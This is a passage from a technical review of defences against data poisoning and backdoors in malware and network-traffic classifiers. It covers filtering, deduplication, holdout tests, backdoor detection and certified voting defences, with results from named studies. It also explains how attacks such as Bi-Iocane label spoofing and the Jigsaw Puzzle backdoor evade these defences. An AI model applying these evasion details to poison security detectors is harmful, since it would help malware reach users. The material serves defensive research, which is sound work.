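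With these records, a vendor can limit how many files each account contributes. If the limit is 20 files per account per month, an attacker needs 300 accounts for one month, or 25 accounts for a year, to place 6,000 poisoning samples, which is 1% of a training set of 600,000. As with limits on the analysts' queue, this works only if accounts are hard to get. The vendor must also know which account each file came from, which is difficult when samples arrive through aggregators. The vendor may know only which company passed the file on, and a limit on that company would block thousands of genuine files too.

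Vendors can't train only on files they already trust. Severi and colleagues describe trusted collections as small sets of vetted programs that vendors combine with outside data. A classifier built from these sets alone would be trained on far fewer unusual but harmless programs and would probably raise more false alarms.

### Copies of the same file

Bi-Iocane uses many slightly different copies of each target file, so removing near-duplicates should weaken it. An ordinary cryptographic hash can't find them, because changing one byte produces a completely different hash. A *fuzzy hash* gives similar files similar values. Dolejš and colleagues used a fuzzy hash called TLSH to remove near-duplicates from their own data, so the method is practical for datasets of at least 100,000 files.

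Yang and colleagues propose limiting how many similar files enter training, or how much weight they get, but did not test this. Their results suggest the limit would have to be strict, since the attack already succeeded in 56% of cases with five copies per target.

Near-copies with opposite labels are a useful warning sign. Suppose a vendor already has a harmless program labelled benign when 100 near-copies labelled malicious arrive. If the vendor lets the majority decide, the attacker's label prevails. If the vendor discards the whole group, the genuine program disappears from the training set, which may also suit the attacker. An analyst could instead examine the original and one copy, which would require only two labels.

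Removing near-duplicates also removes some successive versions of ordinary programs. It does little against a clean-label backdoor, where thousands of different programs share only the trigger. An attacker who uses near-identical copies could pad each one with different content until the fuzzy hashes no longer match, although larger changes might weaken the poison.

### Waiting for better labels

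A vendor can hold new files back for a few weeks and then scan them again, on the assumption that antivirus engines correct their mistakes over time. But this keeps the newest files out of training when a detector needs them most. The vendor can partly avoid this problem by training on provisional labels and correcting them in later rounds.

If an attacker has spoofed the label, waiting can make things worse. In the tests by Kaspersky and Dr.Web, false detections of harmless files spread to more products within days, and a vendor that always accepted the latest verdict would have trained its detector on these errors.

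Yang and colleagues recommend extra checks when engines disagree, when a count is close to the threshold, or when a label changes abruptly. They did not test this advice either, but their VirusTotal results suggest how it would work. The altered harmless programs averaged 25.9 detections, so a check on counts near a threshold of ten would usually miss them. An abrupt change might not show up either, because each altered program is a new file with no scanning history. Disagreement between engines is a better clue, since about 26 of more than 70 engines flagged the altered programs, compared with 52 for the unaltered malware. But new malware can also have a moderate count, so this check would select many genuine files too.

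### A second label from a sandbox or an analyst

A second label helps if its source makes different mistakes from the first. A sandbox, which runs a program in isolation and records what it does, is a good choice against label spoofing because a harmless program with a few bytes copied from malware still behaves harmlessly. Some of the Bi-Iocane copies might not run, because Yang and colleagues kept the file headers valid but did not require the programs to work. A vendor could refuse to train on files that don't run, but it would also lose genuine programs that need a component or hardware the sandbox lacks.

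The amount of work depends on how many files need a second label. Severi and colleagues ran each program for up to 120 seconds. At 120 seconds each, running all 1.8 million files that VirusTotal receives each day would keep 2,500 sandboxes busy around the clock. Analysts are much slower than sandboxes, so a vendor would have to reserve them for disputed files. The analysts would also have to judge those files without looking up the engines' verdicts.

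Neither method stops a clean-label backdoor, because the benign label on its poisoning samples is correct.

### Voting by models from different days

The remaining checks compare samples with each other or with a model. In 2008, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, in *Casting out Demons*, proposed one for anomaly detectors. The method works like this:

1. Split the training traffic into short time slices.
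2. Train a small model, called a micro-model, on each slice.
3. Use every micro-model to label every item in the training data as normal or abnormal.
4. Remove the items that too many micro-models find abnormal, and train the final detector on the rest.

In its simplest form, with $N$ micro-models, let $a_i(x)$ be 1 if the $i$-th model finds item $x$ abnormal and 0 otherwise. The detector learns from $x$ only if

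$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i(x) \le v,$$

where $v$ is the largest share of "abnormal" votes the operator accepts.

With 30 one-day slices and $v = 0.5$, suppose a micro-model classifies an attack as normal only if its own slice contained it. If the attack appears on three days, 27 of the 30 models classify it as abnormal, and the method removes it. If the attacker repeats it on 20 days, only ten models do, and it stays in the training set. The method therefore relies on poison being brief, so it is poorly suited to the slow poisoning of traffic detectors described earlier, in which the attacker adds a little more junk traffic every week.

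Harmless events can be brief too. A backup that runs once a month would get 29 "abnormal" votes and be removed from the training data, so the detector might flag the next one. Cretu and colleagues report that the method significantly improved the quality of unlabelled training data. They also suggest combining models from several networks, which would help against an attacker who has poisoned only one of them.

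### Three filters against a shared trigger

Severi and colleagues tested three filters against their own clean-label backdoor on Windows programs. The attacker added the trigger to 6,000 benign programs, using only the 17 features that can be edited without breaking the program. The defender searched the files labelled benign for suspicious ones, using only the 32 features that mattered most to the classifier.

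The first filter, *spectral signatures*, finds the direction in which the files vary most and removes the 15% with the highest scores along it. The second, HDBSCAN, groups files into dense clusters and discards some from each cluster, with a probability that depends on how well separated the cluster is. The third, an *isolation forest*, repeatedly splits the data at random values and treats a file as unusual if a few splits are enough to isolate it.

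The table gives the results for the LightGBM detector. We calculated the share of benign programs removed from a total of 300,000.

| Trigger | Filter | Poison removed | Benign programs removed | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, common values | Spectral signatures | 16.0% | 15.0% | 44.2% | 33.2% |
| Independent, common values | HDBSCAN | 56.2% | 31.1% | 44.2% | 29.5% |
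| Independent, common values | Isolation forest | 100% | 3.8% | 44.2% | 0.8% |
| Combined | Spectral signatures | 5.5% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 20.7% |
| Combined | HDBSCAN | 26.8% | 38.4% | 16.8% | 15.7% |
| Combined | Isolation forest | 3.4% | 3.0% | 16.8% | 16.3% |

Discarding files at random would remove the same share of poison as of benign programs. Spectral signatures did barely better than that against the independent trigger and clearly worse against the combined one. The isolation forest worked almost perfectly against the independent trigger, though it also discarded 11,480 benign programs. It did no better than chance against the combined trigger, which uses values that occur together in real programs.

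Even the isolation forest depended on the reduction to 32 features. With all 2,351 features, it found only about 1% of the poison. On Android apps, it found none when it used all the features. The defender therefore has to guess correctly that the attacker used features that matter to the classifier.

The attack success rates are less reliable than the removal counts. When Severi and colleagues tried spectral signatures on a neural network with a combined trigger, the filter removed 904 of the 6,000 poisoned files, about as many as random selection would have removed. Yet attack success fell from 15.4% to 3.1%. Variation between training runs may explain part of such differences.

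### Building a clean set cluster by cluster

Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, developed a filter that does not need a collection of clean data. It starts from the idea that samples with the same trigger have similar values in a few important features and so form small clusters. It has five steps:

1. Fit a decision tree to the data and keep the most important features, four for network traffic or 16 for Windows programs.
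2. Group the samples labelled benign into clusters.
3. Assume that the largest cluster is clean, and train a model on it together with all samples labelled malicious.
4. Measure the model's average error on every other cluster, add the 5% of clusters with the lowest error to the clean set, and retrain. Repeat until the clean set contains 80% of the clusters.
5. Remove suspicious clusters, or "patch" them by overwriting their most important features with values drawn at random from the model's training data so far.

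The simplest version treats the last 20% of clusters as suspicious. A second version measures how much the model's error on a cluster drops after the model trains on it. An unusually large drop suggests that the model learned something from the cluster that it could not have learned from the other data, such as a trigger.

The next table shows how the second version performed on a tenth of the EMBER data, again with LightGBM. Each figure is the attack success rate averaged over a few runs.

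| Trigger | Poisoning rate | No defence | Clusters removed | Clusters patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 34.3% | 6.5% | 36.1% |
| Independent | 2% | 59.4% | 6.4% | 47.2% |
| Independent | 4% | 98.7% | 7.0% | not reported |
| Combined | 1% | 9.1% | 1.8% | 36.0% |
| Combined | 2% | 19.2% | 1.5% | 36.4% |
| Combined | 4% | 49.0% | 1.5% | not reported |

Removing clusters worked well even against the combined trigger, which had defeated the earlier filters, but patching often made the attack more successful. The replacement values came from a pool that included both malware and benign programs. Patched files kept their benign labels, so the model may have learned to associate values typical of malware with benign files.

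Severi and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy rather than the number of clean samples lost. Detectors trained after removal flagged 2.0% to 2.4% of harmless programs, compared with 1.7% to 1.8% after patching. A difference of half a percentage point would mean 5,000 more false alarms per million harmless files, which many vendors would find hard to accept.

Filtering harmed detection much more in a test on botnet traffic. Removing the last 20% of clusters cut attack success against a boosted-tree model from between 51% and 88% to at most 6.5%, and F1 stayed between 86% and 97%. But a neural network's F1 was only 46% to 65% after filtering, so the defended detector would have been little use. The version based on unusual drops in error kept the boosted trees' F1 at about 97%, but at four of the five poisoning rates the attack still succeeded in 30% to 53% of cases.

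The method also treats every sample labelled malicious as trustworthy. That is reasonable for a clean-label backdoor, which hides in benign files, but the method would miss harmless programs that antivirus engines had wrongly flagged. An attacker who knows about the filter could also build part of the trigger from unimportant features, so that the poisoned samples no longer cluster. Severi and colleagues expect this would also weaken the backdoor, but they did not test it.

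### Telling poison from ordinary change

A filter that rejects unusual samples can defeat the purpose of retraining, because new software and new malware are unusual too. In *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2024), Yudin, Reddy and colleagues tried to distinguish poisoned samples from merely new ones. They assumed that the current model already contained a backdoor and used its responses to identify samples with the trigger.

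Their method replaces some of a sample's most important features with values from random samples of another class, usually malware. If the features include the trigger, the model may suddenly stop calling the sample benign. Let $z_0(x)$ be the model's malware score for sample $x$, and $\bar z_k(x)$ the average score after many random replacements of $k$ features. The method measures

$$\Delta_k(x) = 100\left|\frac{\bar z_k(x) - z_0(x)}{z_0(x)}\right|.$$

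In one test, Yudin and colleagues used a neural network that classified traffic from raw bytes. They left Gmail out of the training data so that it could stand in for a new application. When they replaced 100 bytes, the score changed by about 225% on average for poisoned samples, 150% for Gmail and 25% to 75% for familiar traffic.

Yudin and colleagues found that the best cut-off across their traffic models was between 140% and 160%. Gmail's average lies in the middle of that range, so the method might reject a lot of genuine new traffic. They plotted the detection rate minus the highest false positive rate, but did not give the share of clean samples wrongly removed. They did report errors for an earlier method, DUBIOUS, which caught 96% of poisoned traffic but had an overall error rate of 32%, mostly because it rejected clean samples. When they tested it with Gmail as the unfamiliar application,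 the error rate rose to 72%.

Because the formula divides by the original score, a sample with a score close to zero can show a large percentage change without containing any trigger. The tests may have favoured the method, because the researchers kept only traffic models in which the backdoor worked more than 75% of the time.

On Android, poisoned apps again showed the largest average change, followed by unfamiliar malware. But testing each app required 10,000 random replacements at every noise level. The method also works only if the model already has a backdoor. It might stop triggered malware from entering later training sets under a benign label, but it probably wouldn't find the first batch of poisoned samples, which arrives while the model is still clean.

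### Agreement between three models

Dolejš and colleagues used a simpler filter against malware that an attacker had altered to look benign. They trained three LightGBM models on a separate reference set. One used the distribution of bytes in a file, another used its text strings and libraries, and the third used its structure. A file could enter the training set only if all three agreed.

The filter stopped 95.6% of the most heavily altered malware, which had eight sets of added imports and eight added sections, and kept 84.5% of clean data. Suppose a feed contains 9,000 clean files and 1,000 of these altered ones. The filter would let through 44 poisoned files and 7,605 clean ones, cutting the share of poison from 10% to 0.6%. It would also hold back 1,395 clean files. At 80 files a day, analysts would need more than 17 days to review them.

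Most of the protection came from the structural model, which stopped 94.2% of the altered files on its own. The other two models stopped 25.0% and 18.4%. On ordinary test files, the structural model had a false alarm rate of 4.8%, compared with 17.6% for the byte model. A vendor using only the structural model might therefore get nearly the same protection and lose fewer clean files, though Dolejš and colleagues did not report how much clean data it would keep.

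The 95.6% filter rate applies only to the heaviest changes, which did little damage even without a filter. The lightest changes, which added only a few imports, lowered detection the most. Dolejš and colleagues say the structural model can detect added imports well, but they don't give a matching filter rate for these files. In a real pipeline, the three models would also become outdated and probably disagree more often about new software.

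### Why near-copies with false labels get through

Yang and colleagues tested five filters and partitioned training against Bi-Iocane. They used 100 mislabelled copies for each of 60 targets, and each filter removed the most suspicious 5% of files from each class. With labels from 13 antivirus engines, average attack success fell from 92.1% to between 82.1% and 86.7%.

| Filter | Success with 13-engine labels | Success with Microsoft Defender labels |
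|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 97.9% |
| Spectral signatures | 86.7% | 93.1% |
| Sphere and slab | 86.2% | 90.4% |
| SCAn | 84.3% | 92.5% |
| Beatrix | 83.1% | 88.8% |
| Loss-based | 82.1% | 88.5% |

These are the paper's averages. Some differ by up to about 1.9 percentage points from the average of the eight detectors' individual results, but this doesn't change the overall finding.

The filters could discard enough samples to remove most or all of the poison, which made up only 3.7% of the training set. They missed much of it because they look for samples that are unusual within their class. Each class contains very different programs, so many correctly labelled files are unusual too. Suppose benign files lie at an average distance of 10 from the centre of their class, with a standard deviation of 3. If the distances follow a normal distribution, a filter that removes the furthest 5% discards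 files beyond a distance of about 15. It would keep malware wrongly labelled benign at a distance of 12, and discard some rare programs that really are benign.

The copies also hide each other from filters that search for isolated points. A single mislabelled file would mostly have neighbours with the opposite label, but each of 100 copies has 99 neighbours with the same wrong label. The 6,000 poisoned files do not share a trigger either. They form 60 separate groups, each about 0.06% of the training set, so a filter that looks for one common pattern has little to detect.

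Even a filter that caught most of the copies might not have stopped the attack. In the undefended tests, the attack's average success rate was still 83.3% with 50 copies per target and 82.1% with 25. A filter that removed three quarters of the copies could therefore produce about the same success rates as these filters did. Yang and colleagues report only the final success rates, so we can't tell how much poison each filter removed.

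### Measuring a sample's effect

The most direct check is to train a small model with and without a sample and see whether the sample makes it worse. Nelson and colleagues proposed this in 2008 for the SpamBayes filter and called it *reject on negative impact*, or RONI. For each new message $Q$, it works as follows:

1. Take a random training set $T$ of 20 messages and a validation set $V$ of 50 from mail the filter already has.
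2. Train one filter on $T$ and another on $T$ plus $Q$.
3. Count how many messages in $V$ each filter misclassifies.
4. Repeat with five different pairs of sets, and reject $Q$ if it causes too many extra errors on average.

If $e(T, V)$ is the number of errors on $V$ after training on $T$, the average effect is

$$I(Q) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\Big[e(T_i \cup \{Q\}, V_i) - e(T_i, V_i)\Big].$$

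Nelson and colleagues tested this vetting method on 120 ordinary spam messages and 15 repetitions of each of seven versions of the dictionary attack. Every attack message reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, while the most harmful ordinary spam message reduced it by 4.4. A cut-off between these two values rejected every attack message and no ordinary spam. With only 120 ordinary messages, though, the test could easily have missed a true false-rejection rate of 2%.

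RONI works only if one poisoned sample does measurable damage on its own and that damage shows up in the validation set. Dictionary spam meets both conditions because one message contains tens of thousands of words and the trial filter is trained on only 20 others. A single poisoned program among 600,000 would hardly change a malware classifier, and a classifier trained on 20 programs would be too inaccurate to give a useful comparison. Larger trial models would take a lot of computation, since checking 10,000 files a month with five trials each requires 50,000 training runs, even if the vendor reuses the five models trained without the new file.

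A vendor could save time by testing samples in batches, such as all files from one account. The combined effect would be easier to measure, but a few poisoned files could then make the vendor discard the whole batch. The reference mail or files used in the test must also be clean, or samples that agree with earlier poisoned data may score well.

RONI failed against targeted spam because the attack affects a future message that isn't in the validation set. Backdoors and Bi-Iocane pose the same problem, since they do most of their damage to files with the trigger or to a few chosen targets. A vendor can guard popular harmless programs by putting them in the validation set, but it can't do this for malware that nobody has written yet.

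## Robust training and holdout tests before release

Some poisoned samples will get past any set of filters, so the vendor still has to test whether the new model is safe to release.

### Building a trusted holdout

A trusted holdout is only useful if no files from the public feed can enter it. The vendor could collect malware for the holdout from its own investigations of attacks on customers, and get harmless programs directly from the companies that make them. Analysts or sandbox runs should supply the labels. If the antivirus engines that label the training data also labelled the holdout, a spoofed file would get the same wrong label in both, and the test would count the model's mistake as correct.

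The holdout files must also be recent, which is hard when analysts can label only a few hundred a month. At that rate, a holdout of several thousand files might span a year, so the vendor should look at the newest months separately.

Dolejš and colleagues met some of these conditions. They removed near-duplicates before splitting their data, so the holdout didn't contain slightly changed copies of training files, and neither the attacker nor the defender saw the holdout during training. But the holdout came from the same collections as the rest of the data, so any labelling mistakes in those collections would have affected it too.

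The holdout test clearly showed the most damaging attack. Of about 1,250 malicious files, the detector missed roughly 109 more after the attack than before it. The other four versions of the attack each made the detector miss only 16 to 22 more files, which could be chance. A vendor who looked only at the area under the ROC curve would have missed even the worst attack, so the test should measure detection and false alarms at the cut-off the vendor plans to use.

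Measuring the false alarm rate takes more files because vendors tolerate so few false alarms. At a rate of 0.1%, a model flags about one in 1,000 harmless files, so a holdout with 1,000 harmless files can't show whether the rate has doubled. With 100,000, a doubling means 200 false alarms instead of 100. Holdouts can be smaller when the increase is large. When Lan and colleagues poisoned a fifth of the training set, the linear classifier's false alarm rate rose from 1.7% to 12.0%, which even 1,000 harmless files would reveal.

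A holdout test also becomes less reliable if the vendor keeps adjusting a model until it passes, because the model gradually becomes fitted to those particular files. Replacing some of the files every month reduces this overfitting and keeps the set recent.

### When the holdout comes from the feed

It is cheaper to set aside a random part of the feed, but that part then contains the same share of poison, with the same false labels. Let $q$ be the share of mislabelled poison in the holdout, $A$ the model's accuracy on all other files, and $B$ the share of the poison on which the model agrees with the false label. The vendor measures an accuracy of

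$$(1-q)A + qB.$$

Suppose 3% of the holdout files are poison with false labels, and a clean model agrees with 10% of those labels while a poisoned model agrees with 80%. This raises the poisoned model's measured accuracy by 2.1 percentage points relative to the clean model's, enough to hide a loss of almost 2.2 points on the other files. If the loss is smaller than that, the vendor will think the poisoned model is better.

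Clean-label poison has correct labels, so it doesn't distort the holdout score. The test still misses the poison, because the attacker hasn't yet released any malware with the trigger that the holdout set could include.

### Why a clean holdout misses targeted attacks

Yang and colleagues tested Bi-Iocane, their attack using false antivirus labels, on a clean set of about 48,200 files that included all 60 targets. If a model misjudged every target and nothing else changed, its accuracy would fall by only 0.12 percentage points. A real vendor's holdout would probably contain few or none of the targets, so the fall would be even smaller.

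The largest average loss in F1, 0.15 points, came from models poisoned for a single target, the WannaCry ransomware. Poisoning for all 60 targets lowered F1 by only 0.06 to 0.08 points. One misjudged file among 48,200 can lower accuracy by about 0.002 points, so nearly all of the 0.15 must come from other differences between the models. In one set of poisoned models for a detector that reads sequences of instructions, F1 had a standard deviation of 1.6 points and averaged higher than the clean model's. An alarm on F1 sensitive enough to catch Bi-Iocane would therefore go off after almost every retraining.

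### Checking families, important programs and changed verdicts

The vendor can measure detection separately for each malware family to find damage that barely changes the overall score. Suppose a holdout has 24,000 malicious files, including 100 from one family, and the detector used to catch 95 of those 100 but now catches 20. Overall detection falls by only 0.3 percentage points, while detection of that family falls by 75.

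Most malware families have too few samples for reliable per-family testing. In the Android data that Yang and colleagues used for Jigsaw Puzzle, a backdoor that protects one malware family, 13 of the 400 families supplied 80% of the malware. The other 387 averaged fewer than eight samples each. If a third of the data is set aside for testing, each of these families has two or three test samples on average, and a detector may miss all of them by chance. Per-family results also can't reveal Jigsaw Puzzle, because the backdoor doesn't affect malware without the trigger.

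Harmless programs are easier to protect. A vendor can keep a list of important ones that an attacker might want blocked, such as operating system files and popular apps, and refuse to release any model that flags one. At the highest poisoning rate, Bi-Iocane made the detectors flag 87.5% of its harmless targets, so a list with all 30 of them would have produced about 26 alarms. Yang and colleagues did not test such a list. It would probably omit small developers' programs, and the vendor would have to add new versions promptly. In the incident Kaspersky described, the false alarms began when the affected services released updates.

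If the listed programs are also in the training set, the test mostly shows whether the model has memorized them. Keeping some versions out of training would better show how the model will classify the programs' next releases.

Analysts can also run the old and new models on the same files and examine every changed verdict. Clean detectors classified all 60 of Bi-Iocane's targets correctly, so at the highest poisoning rate, about 55 of them would show up as changed verdicts if they were in the comparison. If ordinary retraining also changed the verdict on 1% of the 48,200 test files, or 482, analysts who review 80 files a day could check all 537 changes in about a week. They could start with files that most antivirus engines still flag as malicious but the new model classifies as benign.

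The comparison doesn't need labelled files, so the vendor can use far more files than a holdout contains. But at the same rate of change, a million files would produce 10,000 ordinary changes, and the analysts would again have to choose a small sample. The old model must also be clean, so it helps to compare against a much older one too, as with slowly poisoned traffic detectors.

### Trial deployment and going back

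In a trial deployment, the new model runs on a small share of customers' computers while the old one still makes the decisions. The vendor can see what the new model would have blocked without it actually blocking any programs. If one in 10,000 customers uses a program, a trial on 100,000 computers would find it on about ten of them. If one in a million uses it, the trial would have about a 10% chance of finding it.

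Trials are much better at finding false alarms than missed malware, because a customer or developer will notice a wrongly blocked program, but malware that gets through may go unnoticed. An attacker with a backdoor can also wait until the trial ends to use the trigger.

If a poisoned model is released, the quickest remedy is to go back to an earlier one, provided the vendor kept it and knows when the poisoning began. Suppose the first poisoning samples arrived in March and the vendor notices the damage in August. Every model since March may be poisoned, so the last safe one is February's, which was trained without the last six months of new malware. In the test by Chen and colleagues, F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months.

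The old model can therefore only be a stopgap. The next retraining will bring the problem back unless the vendor also removes the poison from the training set. If the vendor has records of where each file came from, it can delete everything from the suspicious accounts and retrain from scratch. Waiting for new data to outweigh the poison is slower and took nine months on average in the experiment by McFadden and colleagues.

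### Searching a model for a backdoor

A vendor who doesn't know the trigger can still search the model for signs of one. Yang and colleagues tried several methods for doing this on Jigsaw Puzzle.

Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest change that gives every file the same verdict. In a backdoored model this change should be unusually small, because the trigger already has that effect. It was designed for models with many classes, where one class with a much smaller trigger than the rest stands out. A malware detector has only two classes, so Yang and colleagues compared clean models with backdoored ones instead.

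To make files look benign, the search had to switch on 21 features for each of three clean models, and 28, 20 and 22 for the backdoored ones. Each set of changes worked on more than 99% of files. Even clean models had small combinations of features that made almost any malware look benign, so finding one didn't show that anyone had planted it.

MNTD looks for differences in how clean and backdoored models respond to the same inputs:

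1. Train many models, half of them clean and half with random backdoors.
2. Give every model the same set of artificial inputs and record its answers.
3. Train a second classifier to tell from the answers which models have a backdoor.
4. Give the inputs to the suspect model and let the second classifier judge its answers.

Yang and colleagues trained 4,608 models for this and let the method improve its inputs during training. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

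| Backdoor | AUC of MNTD |
|---|---|
| Severi and colleagues' combined trigger, Windows | 0.919 |
| Backdoor for all malware, Android | 0.960 |
| Jigsaw Puzzle, features set directly | 0.518–0.545 |
| Jigsaw Puzzle, trigger built from real code | 0.514–0.524 |
| Same, when the defender knows which features have usable code | 0.476–0.515 |

MNTD can find the combined trigger that defeated several data filters, but it can't find Jigsaw Puzzle. Yang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the backdoor's selectivity. Their own results suggest that selectivity isn't the whole explanation, because MNTD also missed a backdoor for the Cussul family whose trigger let through 66% of other malware.

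The tests also differed in how MNTD was trained, which may matter. For the ordinary Android backdoor, it was trained on triggers made from the features most typical of benign apps, the same features the attack used. For Jigsaw Puzzle, it had to be trained on random features. Training MNTD on selective backdoors might work better, but Yang and colleagues left such defences to future work.

STRIP, a third method, examines files when the detector scans them. It mixes a file's features with those of 100 clean files, one at a time, and checks whether the verdict stays the same, which would suggest that a trigger determines it. STRIP's AUC was 0.801 for the ordinary backdoor and 0.396 to 0.486 for Jigsaw Puzzle, so files with the selective trigger looked slightly less suspicious than clean ones. Activation clustering, which looks for two distinct groups within each class in the model's last hidden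 layer, was no more useful. When group size was the criterion, it flagged the benign class in two of three poisoned models and two of three clean ones. It also flagged the malware class every time, though that class was not poisoned.

A defender could search for a separate backdoor in every malware family, but Yang and colleagues point out that the attacker could then split a family into smaller groups and give each its own trigger. They suggest removing features specific to one family, because a selective backdoor relies on them, though the classifier would also lose that information.

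Repairing a model may be more practical than deciding whether it has a backdoor. *PBP* (2024) presents a way to remove backdoors after training and tests it on two attacks, Jigsaw Puzzle and the one by Severi and colleagues. It reports that attack success fell from 100% to almost 0%. If the repair reduces accuracy only slightly, a vendor could apply it to every model before release without checking for a backdoor first.

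### Voting by models trained on separate data

All these checks can fail against an attack their designers didn't foresee. A *certified defence* instead comes with a proof that no attack of a certain size can change a verdict. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe one that works with any kind of classifier:

1. Compute a hash of each labelled training file and use it to put the file in one of $k$ groups.
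2. Train a separate model on each group.
3. Show every new file to all $k$ models and take the verdict with the most votes.

The hash depends only on the file and its label, so adding one file can't move any other to a different group. One poisoning sample therefore affects one group, one model and at most one vote. A changed vote takes one from the leading verdict and gives one to the other, which narrows the lead by two. If the leading verdict has $n_1$ votes and the other $n_2$, the result can withstand

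$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

poisoning samples, where $t$ is 0 if a tie would go to the leading verdict and 1 if it wouldn't.

Suppose 100 models vote 80 to 20 that a file is malicious. Thirty changed votes would produce a tie, so the verdict can withstand 30 poisoning samples if the vendor treats ties as malicious, and 29 if it doesn't. Even a unanimous vote can't withstand more than $k/2$, where $k$ is the number of models. A new upload counts as one toward these limits, but altering an existing file or its label counts as two, because it amounts to removing one sample and adding another.

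The guarantee is only that the verdict stays the same, so the verdict can still be wrong. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that voting also protects against backdoors, provided the trigger wouldn't fool the models if they were trained without poisoned data. In malware detection, the trigger often would fool them. In tests by Yang, Lie and Papernot, adding the trigger got more than 70% of malware past a classifier trained on clean data.

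Yang and colleagues tried this defence on Bi-Iocane with five models. Average attack success fell from 92.1% to 86.4% with labels from 13 engines, and from 97.9% to 88.9% with labels from Microsoft Defender. With five models, even a unanimous verdict is guaranteed to withstand only two poisoning samples. The attack used 100 per target, so the guarantee didn't apply.

We would expect roughly this result, because dividing 100 copies among five groups leaves about 20 in each, and the poisoning rate within a group stays the same as in the whole training set. Without a defence, 25 copies per target had succeeded 82.1% of the time. In this test, the guarantee would also have had to cover all 6,000 poison samples for the 60 targets, since any of them might change a vote.

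### What a larger guarantee costs

More models allow a larger guarantee, but each model learns from fewer files. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on images of handwritten digits (MNIST), everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB). We calculated the number of images per model from the size of each training set. The last column gives the number of poisoning samples the defence can withstand for at least half of the test images.

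| Images | Models | Images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Samples withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Voting can make up for the weakness of individual models when the task is easy, such as recognizing digits. On harder tasks, adding models can reduce both accuracy and the guarantee against poisoning, because weak models disagree more and the winning label's lead shrinks.

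Malware detection is probably one of the harder tasks. If the models' votes split 80 to 20, the vendor would need about 335 models to withstand the 100 samples that Bi-Iocane used for a single target. Bi-Iocane's training set had about 168,700 files, so each model would be trained on about 500. Jigsaw Puzzle also used about 100 samples, in a training set of roughly 100,000 apps. Each of 335 models would then be trained on about 300 apps. Only 30 of those would be malicious, drawn from 400 malware families, so an 80 to 20 vote would be optimistic. Against the 6,000 samples that Severi and colleagues used on Windows, the vendor would need at least 12,000 models, with 50 files each, even if the vote were unanimous.

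Running hundreds of models on every scanned file also takes a lot of computation. Nested Training, an earlier ensemble method for security data, uses models trained on different subsets to clean the training set. Severi and colleagues (2024) say it is computationally expensive and makes detection worse.

The guarantee is also easy to lose by accident, because one poisoned file can affect every model if they share a step that uses the whole training set. Levine and Feizi had to correct an existing training program that scaled every group's images with values calculated from the whole set. Malware classifiers often have similar steps. For example, the Jigsaw Puzzle experiments used a linear model to pick 10,000 features before training. Old poison could also reach every group's model if they all started from last month's shared model.

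Levine and Feizi also describe a version for attackers who can only change labels. Every model learns general features from all the files without their labels, then uses the labels of its own group. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 such models reached 89.0% accuracy, compared with 44.5% for 1,000 models of the ordinary version, and withstood 392 changed labels for half of the images. This version would suit a vendor that has a fixed collection of files and buys only the labels, but it doesn't cover attackers who upload new files.

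Better ways of grouping the training samples have brought small gains. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reuses each sample in several models in a planned way, which Severi and colleagues call a modest improvement. Further gains may also be limited. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs $n$ clean samples to judge a file correctly, the number of poisoning samples that a training set of $N$ samples can withstand is roughly proportional to $N/n$. If this is right, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as the models make the best use of their data. For a detector that needs 10,000 files, a training set of 10 million could withstand on the order of 1,000 poisoning samples, or 0.01% of the set.

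A vendor might get more practical protection by grouping samples differently. Levine and Feizi allow any fixed grouping rule that depends only on the sample itself. With a fuzzy hash, most of Bi-Iocane's 100 near-copies might land in the same group and change only one vote. Grouping files by the account that sent them would protect more, because the guarantee would then be measured in accounts instead of files. Nobody in these studies tested either idea. Both have the drawback that if all samples of a new malware family land in one group, only one model learns to recognise it, and the others will probably outvote it.

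### Random subsets and added noise

*Bagging* trains each model on files drawn at random from the whole training set, so the subsets can overlap. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) gives a guarantee for this approach. A simplified version shows how it works. If $m$ of $N$ files are poisoned and each model draws $e$ files, the chance that a model sees any poison is

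$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{m}{N}\right)^e.$$

Poisoning can change a model's vote only if that model trained on a poisoned sample. If 80% of models agree on a verdict, it stands as long as each model's chance of drawing a poisoned sample is below 30%. With 100 poisoned samples among 100,000 apps, each model can draw at most 356 apps. That is close to the roughly 300 per model in the example with separate groups, so random drawing doesn't avoid the basic trade-off. The guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong because the vendor can train only a limited number of models.

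BagFlip extends bagging to defend against backdoors. According to Rose and Oprea (2026) in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, it also randomly changes features and labels in each model's training data. They write that smoothing defences of this kind add noise to the tested file too, which makes a small trigger less likely to survive.

This kind of noise is poorly suited to typical Android features. If the defence flips each yes-or-no feature with a probability of 10%, a trigger of 20 features survives intact only 12% of the time. But an average app in the Jigsaw Puzzle data has about 50 of 10,000 features switched on, and the noise would switch on nearly 1,000 others. The models can be trained on equally noisy data, but most of the switched-on features would still be noise. Even on simpler data, guarantees against triggers have been weak.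 Severi and colleagues cite a defence that could certify only 36% of MNIST images against changes to two pixels.

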